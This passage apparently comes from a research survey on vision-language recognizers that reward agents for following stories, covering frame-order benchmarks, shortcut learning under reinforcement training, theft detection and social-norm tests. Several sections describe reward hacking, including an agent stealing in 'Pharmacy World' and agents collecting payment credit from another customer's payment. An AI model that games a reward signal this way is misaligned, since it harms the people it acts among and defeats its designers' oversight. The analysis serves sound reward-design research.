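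GPT-4o scored 2% on rearranged videos in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97% a year later, but the tests differ too much for these scores to show rapid progress. EvOrderBench's questions cover two actions in carefully chosen frames and include "unclear" as an answer. TOC-Bench's questions cover several events and were selected to be hard, which is why GPT-5.5 scored 24.8% on ordering in May 2026. The papers on VECTOR, NOAH and TempVS appeared before the newest models and give no scores for them. The safest conclusion is that the best commercial models can now tell when a few frames don't establish an order, if prompted to, and that most models people can run themselves cannot do so reliably. A recognizer has to answer many questions during training, so cost may well push researchers towards models they can run themselves.

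### Training that teaches a model to ignore the order

A recognizer can also get worse at using the video. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, rewarding it almost entirely for correct answers.

To measure how much the model depended on the order of events, Xu asked it each question twice, once with the video intact and once with its frames shuffled, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The test used a separate set of five-option questions. At first, 75% to 78% of the answers stayed the same. The share rose to 91% between about the 16th and the 24th training step, and a second run with a different random seed gave almost exactly the same result.

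Xu calls this a visual shortcut. The name is a little strong, because a model may correctly identify a red car from shuffled frames without ignoring anything. The share was also high at the start. But its sudden rise suggests that rewarding the model only for right answers made it rely less on frame order.

The remedy was a penalty of size λ for every correct answer that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled:

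| λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling, late in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

With λ = 1, the share rose to 89% as the effect appeared, then fell to 67% as it reversed. When Xu switched the penalty on before the rise, the share was down to 60% after 50 steps. When Xu switched it on after the rise, the share was still between 78% and 88%. Fifty steps may have been too few, though, since the run that had the penalty throughout also needed time to recover.

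Xu thinks most of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. The reward formula may also have contributed. An answer in the required format earned 1.0 if right and 0.1 if wrong. With λ = 1, a right answer that stayed right after shuffling earned 0, less than a wrong answer. The reward therefore favored wrong answers on questions that don't depend on order. Penalizing only questions about order would be fairer, but it would require sorting the questions first.

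This result comes from one model and one kind of penalty, and it applies only to recognizers trained with rewards. RM-VLM and Demo2Reward keep their recognizers' weights fixed, so those recognizers can't change in this way. But a recognizer fine-tuned with rewards for right answers about ordinary shopping trips, in which customers nearly always pay, could learn to answer "yes" without finding the payment.

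### Credit for a skipped step

For an agent that learns from stories, the danger is that the recognizer reports a step only because that step usually happens. Such a report can still be the best possible guess about what ordinary people do.

Suppose that 99 of 100 customers who leave a pharmacy with tablets have paid, and that the sampled frames show the payment in 95% of the cases where there is one. A recognizer now receives a recording without a visible payment. The odds that the customer paid are

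(99 / 1) × (0.05 / 1) ≈ 5 to 1

A well-calibrated recognizer would therefore output "yes" and be right about five times out of six. But an agent in training isn't drawn from the same population as the customers. If it steals every time, the recognizer outputs "yes" every time and is always wrong. TPR − FPR is then close to 0, so stealing earns the agent more reward than buying.

Nobody has run this experiment with an agent and a story, so this is still a prediction. It is reasonable for many open models, given the results on plausible absent events in NOAH and on unseen actions in EvOrderBench. It is doubtful for GPT-6.1 Sol, at least when the prompt forbids assumptions about unseen actions. Such a prompt also needs a third answer, such as "unclear", besides "yes" and "no", and somebody must decide how the reward machine handles it. If "unclear" counts as "no", the agent loses credit for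 real payments that happened between frames.

### Single frames and a reward machine

One could argue that the model should never judge order. In RM-VLM, the recognizer reports single propositions and the reward machine tracks their sequence. This works well for the campfire example. If the recognizer judges each frame separately, it reports the ashes first, then the lighting, then the stones. A reward machine whose first transition requires the stones does not change state on the first two reports, so the agent earns nothing for the reversed sequence. The story's word order no longer matters either, so the similarity scores' insensitivity to order is not a problem.

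VECTOR allows a rough estimate of the benefit of recognizing clips separately. Every model in that test recognized more than 90% of the actions when it received one clip at a time. A program that collected four separate answers, each 90% reliable, would get the whole list right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), compared with 23% for LLaVA-OneVision on the joined video. For eight events, the figures are 43% and 0.3%. The estimate is generous because Ahn and colleagues chose actions that the models recognize well, and because the clips were already cut where one action ends and the next begins, which nobody does while an agent is acting.

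The individual reports still contain errors, and even a single frame can lead a model to assume a familiar sequence of events. If the frame shows a woman at the door with a pharmacy bag, a model asked "Has she paid?" may make the same guess it made from the full recording. "Is she paying now?" is safer because the frame itself should show the answer.

A single frame often fits more than one event. A still picture of a hand and a coin above the counter could show a customer paying or a pharmacist giving change. Some events leave a lasting result, so the machine can infer them from two states. If one frame shows the lamp off and a later one shows it lit, the machine can infer that somebody turned it on, even if no frame shows the moment it happened. But if the notebook also opened between those frames, the machine receives both changes at once and can't determine their order any better than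 the model could.

Events that leave no lasting result are the hardest to recognize. Feng and colleagues found no evidence of 87% of handling actions, such as touching or lifting an object, in the sets of four frames that left out the middle of the recording. The share was 14% to 25% for actions that move, open or alter an object. Handing over coins belongs mostly with the handling actions, unless the coins stay on the counter.

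The frame rate limits how many events a recognizer can detect without guessing. If a payment is visible for two seconds and the frames are five seconds apart, only 40% of payments appear in any frame. A model can report more than 40% only by guessing from the surrounding events, which raises the false positive rate along with the true positive rate. In a simulator, researchers can save every frame, but this takes more computing time.

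Counting remains difficult too. If the recognizer reports "paying" in the third, fourth and seventh frames, the customer may have paid twice, or the recognizer may have missed two frames of one long payment. The difference doesn't matter for the story "she pays and leaves", but if she pays for her own tablets and then for a stranger's, someone has to write a rule for when one payment ends.

A short run of frames is a possible compromise. It could be long enough to show which way the coins move and too short to include the queue and the door, so the model would have less of the story to complete. But lifting a box takes a second and a conversation with the pharmacist may take a minute, so somebody would have to choose a length for each kind of event.

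## Events defined by social meaning: buying, stealing and waiting one's turn

A short run of frames can show a hand lifting a box of tablets off a pharmacy counter, but it may not show whether the hand belongs to a customer who paid five minutes ago, a thief or the pharmacist's assistant. Many events that carry a story's values also depend on facts outside the picture, so the same movement can be a purchase or a theft.

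To report such an event correctly, a recognizer needs a view of the movement, knowledge of certain earlier facts, and the norm that applies in that place:

| Story event | Movement | Earlier facts | Local norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the tablets | She takes the box | Whether she has paid | Whether customers pay before or after they take the goods |
| She steals the tablets | She takes the box | Whether she has paid or has permission | Whether the box is for sale or a free sample |
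| She waits her turn | She stands near other people | Who arrived before her | Where the line forms and who may go first |

A camera over the counter records the movement. If it runs from the moment she enters, and a reward machine stores what the recognizer reports, the system can also have a record of some earlier facts, such as her handing over coins. Other facts never appear on camera. She may have paid online the night before, or the pharmacist may have told her by phone to help herself. Sometimes a ticket dispenser or a line painted on the floor makes the norm partly visible.

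Theft is especially hard to recognize because it depends on a payment not happening. Suppose 10 of 1,000 customers steal, and a recognizer reports 90% of real payments and no false ones. It misses 99 of the 990 payments. A rule that labels everyone who leaves with tablets and no reported payment as a thief would then label 109 people, 99 of them wrongly. An agent that lost reward whenever the rule labeled it a thief would still learn to pay, because it would lose reward every time it stole but only one time in ten when it paid. But the same reports would be a very poor record of who had stolen.

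### Theft detectors look for hiding

Shops already use cameras to look for shoplifters, so research on theft detection seems the natural place to look for a test. Yagersew (2026), in *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*, gave a general vision-language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, five frames from each of 169 clips recorded in a controlled shop setting. Yagersew works for Paza AI, which developed the paper's theft-detection system, so the results need independent confirmation.

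| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting clips | 51 | 35 |
| Normal clips | 6 | 77 |

About half the clips showed shoplifting. If only one in a hundred did, precision would fall from 89.5% to about 8%. Yagersew attributes the missed thefts to gaps between the frames and expects to catch more in a real shop, where a filter with hand-set limits, which the test did not include, would choose when to call the model.

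The more important limitation is that the normal clips show people walking about or inspecting goods, while the others show people hiding goods in their clothes or bags. *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (2025) describes an earlier dataset with the same two classes, and reports that many other studies use UCF-Crime, which was not designed specifically for shoplifting. Like the two classes, the prompt is based on visible acts. It lists acts such as putting items into a pocket or tucking them under clothing, and does not ask whether the person is stealing.

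This is sensible prompt writing, but it has the model look for concealment instead of theft. A customer who puts the tablets in her bag after paying fits the list, but a thief who carries the box out in plain view does not. A brief search of research papers found no test that kept the movement the same and varied only payment or permission. Such a test would be easy to film, with one actor taking the same box after paying, without paying, and after a nod from the pharmacist.

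### EgoNormia: choosing what to do next

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the best-developed test of social norms in video, instead measures how well a model judges what someone should do next. Given a first-person video, the model picks the most appropriate of five actions for the person wearing the camera, then picks a justification for it. In a separate task, it lists every sensible option.

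One example in the researchers' annotation instructions lists four things a person might do with a bag: unpack it onto a stall table, take utensils out of it for a meal, shoulder it and move forward in a line, or put it down and carry on talking. Any of them could be right, depending on where the person is and what the people around them are doing.

To build such items, the researchers sampled clips from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday first-person recordings. One model described each scene. A language model then generated three altered versions, such as one with the person in a different role, and wrote an action that would be right for each version. The action for the real scene became the intended answer, the other three became wrong options, and "none" was the fifth option. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video.

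Human annotators then checked the rest. About a third of 350 applicants passed a screening test, and two of them had to agree on the best answer to each question, though they could also write their own answer. The researchers settled disagreements or discarded the item, then checked the difficulty and variety of the remaining questions themselves. This left 1,853 questions from 4,446 sampled clips.

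| | Action and justification both right | Action right | Overlap with the sensible options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4% | 92.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.7% | 58.9% | 56.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.0% | 60.2% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 41.5% | 48.3% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 45.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o, without the video | 17.7% | 19.9% | 55.9% |
| Best constant answer | 25.3% | 25.3% | 40.5% |

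The last column divides the number of options that are in both the model's list and the annotators' list by the number that are in at least one of them. GPT-4o scored almost as well on this measure without the video, so the text was largely enough to identify which actions people generally find acceptable. GPT-4o needed the video to pick the best action for the situation.

On average, the eight best models scored lowest on shopping and dining, about 15 percentage points below art and culture. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to scenes with several people and unspoken rules. Models also did comparatively badly on politeness, which includes waiting your turn under the annotators' instructions.

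To find out why models failed, the researchers read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They attribute more than 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperception. However, they count misreading the situation as a failure of normative reasoning, which blurs the line between the two categories. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to support the lift, which would have been reasonable in a gym. For a story recognizer, this kind of mistake should be classed as missing facts about what is going on, and a better list of norms would not fix it.

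Gemini 1.5 Pro's score also depended on how it received the video. It got 45.3% of the questions right when the frames formed a grid in a single image, and 32.3% when it received the video itself. Shuffling the frames in the grid lowered its score to 31.9%. But when it received the frames as separate images, it scored 35.4% with them shuffled and 30.5% with them in order. A model that doesn't use the order of the frames can hardly keep track of who arrived first.

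EgoNormia provides little evidence about theft, because the prompt used to generate its answer options excluded harmful actions. It also tests what a model advises the agent to do next, whereas a recognizer has to report what the agent has just done. A model could know that people should pay for goods and still fail to notice that someone has not paid.

### Whose action it is, and which rule applies

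The models in that table date from 2025 or earlier. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer one, Gemini 3 Flash, on a sample of EgoNormia questions. Replacing one of the answer options with something another person in the scene was doing cut the model's accuracy by nearly half.

Their own benchmark has 1,000 questions about pictures in which several people have different roles. One picture shows a baseball game from behind home plate, where the umpire stands. Qwen3.5 was asked what it should do from that position and chose to hold the bat ready, which is the batter's job. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 66.1% of the questions correctly, while the one person who tried a sample of 200 answered 94.5% correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right answer was to watch or listen, but only 50.9% when it was to act.

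In a pharmacy, a recognizer that uses the agent's own camera has to distinguish the agent's payment from that of the customer in front. EgoGapBench does not test this directly, since its questions are about which action is suitable, not who performed one. But if the confusion it found carried over, an agent could stand behind a paying customer and collect the reward without paying.

Jung and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on an existing collection of first-person video, and all five got worse at the researchers' test. Gemma 4's score fell from 51.7% to 18.4%. The researchers suspect that such footage lets a model rely on the camera wearer's visible hands.

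Local rules are a separate difficulty. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places language models in simulated cafés, shops and post offices, each with a hidden rule. Sixteen of the 50 rules concern the shape of a queue, which may zigzag, bend or run along an edge. The model controls a newcomer for 200 steps. It can see how the others behave, and a red X marks anyone who has just broken the rule. It must then complete its tasks in new episodes without breaking the rule once.

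The best model managed this in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, and people reached 88%, counting the best attempt at each rule. The models also received a written description of every position, so vision was not the obstacle. They sometimes learned from getting a red X themselves but gained little from watching other people. The researchers made the rules arbitrary on purpose, so an ordinary queue should be easier. For an unusual queue, a sentence from somebody who knows the shop would help a model far more than 200 steps of observation.

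Worked examples can also supply norms. Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct actions from the five most similar scenes in their collection, which raised its score on new questions from 39.8% to 49.2%. The correct actions from five random scenes raised it only to 41.3%. People had checked all of these actions by hand.

### Jiminy Cricket: what a weak recognizer costs

Unlike these tests, an older experiment with text games shows what an agent does when its recognizer gets social events wrong. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 adventure games that Infocom published in the 1980s. A group of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of their source code and marking every place where the player does something morally significant.

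Each mark records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and a degree from 1 to 3. Killing a person is bad for others to degree 3, theft to degree 2, and trespassing or attempted theft to degree 1. A "transaction" is good to degree 1 for both the player and others. A bad mark means only that the act has something bad about it, which other considerations might outweigh. When two annotators independently labelled 42 scenes, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95% of the time.

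These annotations are the most thorough kind of hand-written mapping. They are part of the program, which already tracks objects and the player's actions, so the code can mark a theft as it happens.

The agent chose among actions that a language model proposed. To steer it, Hendrycks and colleagues used a classifier trained on short descriptions of everyday moral situations, and changed the agent's estimate of each action's value:

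Q′(*c*, *a*) = Q(*c*, *a*) − 10 · 1[*f*(*a*) > τ]

Here *c* is the situation in the game, *a* is a possible action, and *f*(*a*) is the classifier's score for how immoral the action is. If the score exceeds the decision threshold τ, the action loses 10 points, which in practice rules it out. The researchers set τ at 0.39 so that the classifier would wrongly reject 10% of the harmless actions in a test set. They needed the games' annotations to set this threshold, even though the classifier itself is general.

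For comparison, they also steered the agent with the annotations themselves, which served as a perfect recognizer, or "oracle". In another version, the agent lost 0.5 points of reward after each immoral action instead of avoiding the action beforehand. The immorality score in the table is the sum of the degrees of all acts in one episode that were bad for others.

| Steering | Immorality | Share of available score |
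|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier rules out actions | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Annotations rule out actions | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Classifier reduces reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Annotations reduce reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The classifier lowered immorality by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which its figures do not support.) The annotations lowered immorality by 96%, so the classifier achieved about two fifths of the reduction that a perfect recognizer could. In three of the 25 games, the agent behaved worse with the classifier than without it.

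Part of the gap comes from a weak model. Given a random pair of one immoral and one harmless action, the classifier scores the immoral one higher only 72.5% of the time. A current language model would probably do much better. But the classifier also read only the action, in the form "I take the box." That sentence is the same for a purchase, a theft and a gift, so even a model with perfect moral knowledge could not tell them apart. The experiment does not show how much of the gap each cause explains.

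The last two rows matter most for an agent that learns from story rewards. Even with perfect labels, reducing the reward left nearly ten times as much immorality as ruling actions out. A penalty larger than 0.5 might have narrowed the difference. The researchers point out that reducing the reward has the advantage of letting the system wait to see what the action led to. Likewise, a recognizer that watches camera footage can judge a purchase only after it has happened.

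These agents also earned less than 4% of the available score, so they tested only a small part of what the annotators had marked.

### Norms nobody listed and norms nobody chose

All this could be an argument for models with broad training. In Pharmacy World, one missing reward was enough to make the agent steal. Nobody can write down every courtesy expected in a shop, and six months of annotation covered just 25 old games. A model trained on a large part of what people have written has at least been exposed to most of those courtesies.

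There is good evidence for this, mainly from text. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 predicted how Americans on average judge everyday behaviour. Their predictions accounted for 89% and 91% of the variation in those judgements and were more accurate than nearly every individual's. Some of this ability carries over to images. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five norms, and GPT-4o was right on 98.75% of written cases and 92.5% of images. GPT-4o did far worse on EgoNormia, where several norms often conflict.

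The same training may settle contested norms without anyone choosing the answer. A model can predict the average judgement very well without showing how much people disagree. Frazier and colleagues found such disagreement when preparing to test their comic-strip classifier on other stories. They asked five people to label each of 900 events from an old handbook of plots as normal behaviour or not, and kept the 555 on which at least four agreed. People had split three to two on the other 345, which a recognizer in use would also have to label.

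Researchers usually remove such cases or make the judgment themselves. Frazier and colleagues used only comics from 1995 onwards because conventions had changed since the strip began in 1940, and they acknowledge that their classifier models American values. All of EgoNormia's annotators lived in the United States. Jiminy Cricket marks an act if any of several moral traditions would object to it, and it counts gambling and intoxication as harm to oneself. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against using their scheme in deployed systems. But anyone who disagrees with the scheme can read and change it, which is much harder with norms a model learned in training.

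Models also recognize some cultures' norms better than others'. *VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open video models on scenes from American and Chinese television. The models did worse on the Chinese scenes, especially at recognizing that somebody was following a norm, and larger models were no better at classifying the scenes. The models also had more trouble identifying gestures and other nonverbal evidence than spoken evidence, which makes a queue where nobody speaks harder to judge. The uneven accuracy doesn't prove that the models apply American norms to Chinese scenes, but an agent trained through such a recognizer might well receive less reward for good manners in a Chinese pharmacy than in an American one.

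The two views are compatible, because a model that predicts the majority's judgement well will apply the majority's norm wherever people disagree. This may be what the designer of a story agent wants. The evidence for broad knowledge is stronger because it includes direct comparisons with people. Nobody has yet trained an agent through a visual recognizer and checked which norm it follows where people disagree.

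A designer can avoid part of the problem by replacing "she waits her turn" with visible steps, such as "she takes a ticket" and "she goes to the counter when her number appears". Recognizing these steps requires less knowledge of manners, and other people can see which rule the designer chose. But the designer still has to anticipate cases such as a man with a sick child asking to go first, and write a rule that covers them. Some people would let him through, and others would tell him to take a ticket.
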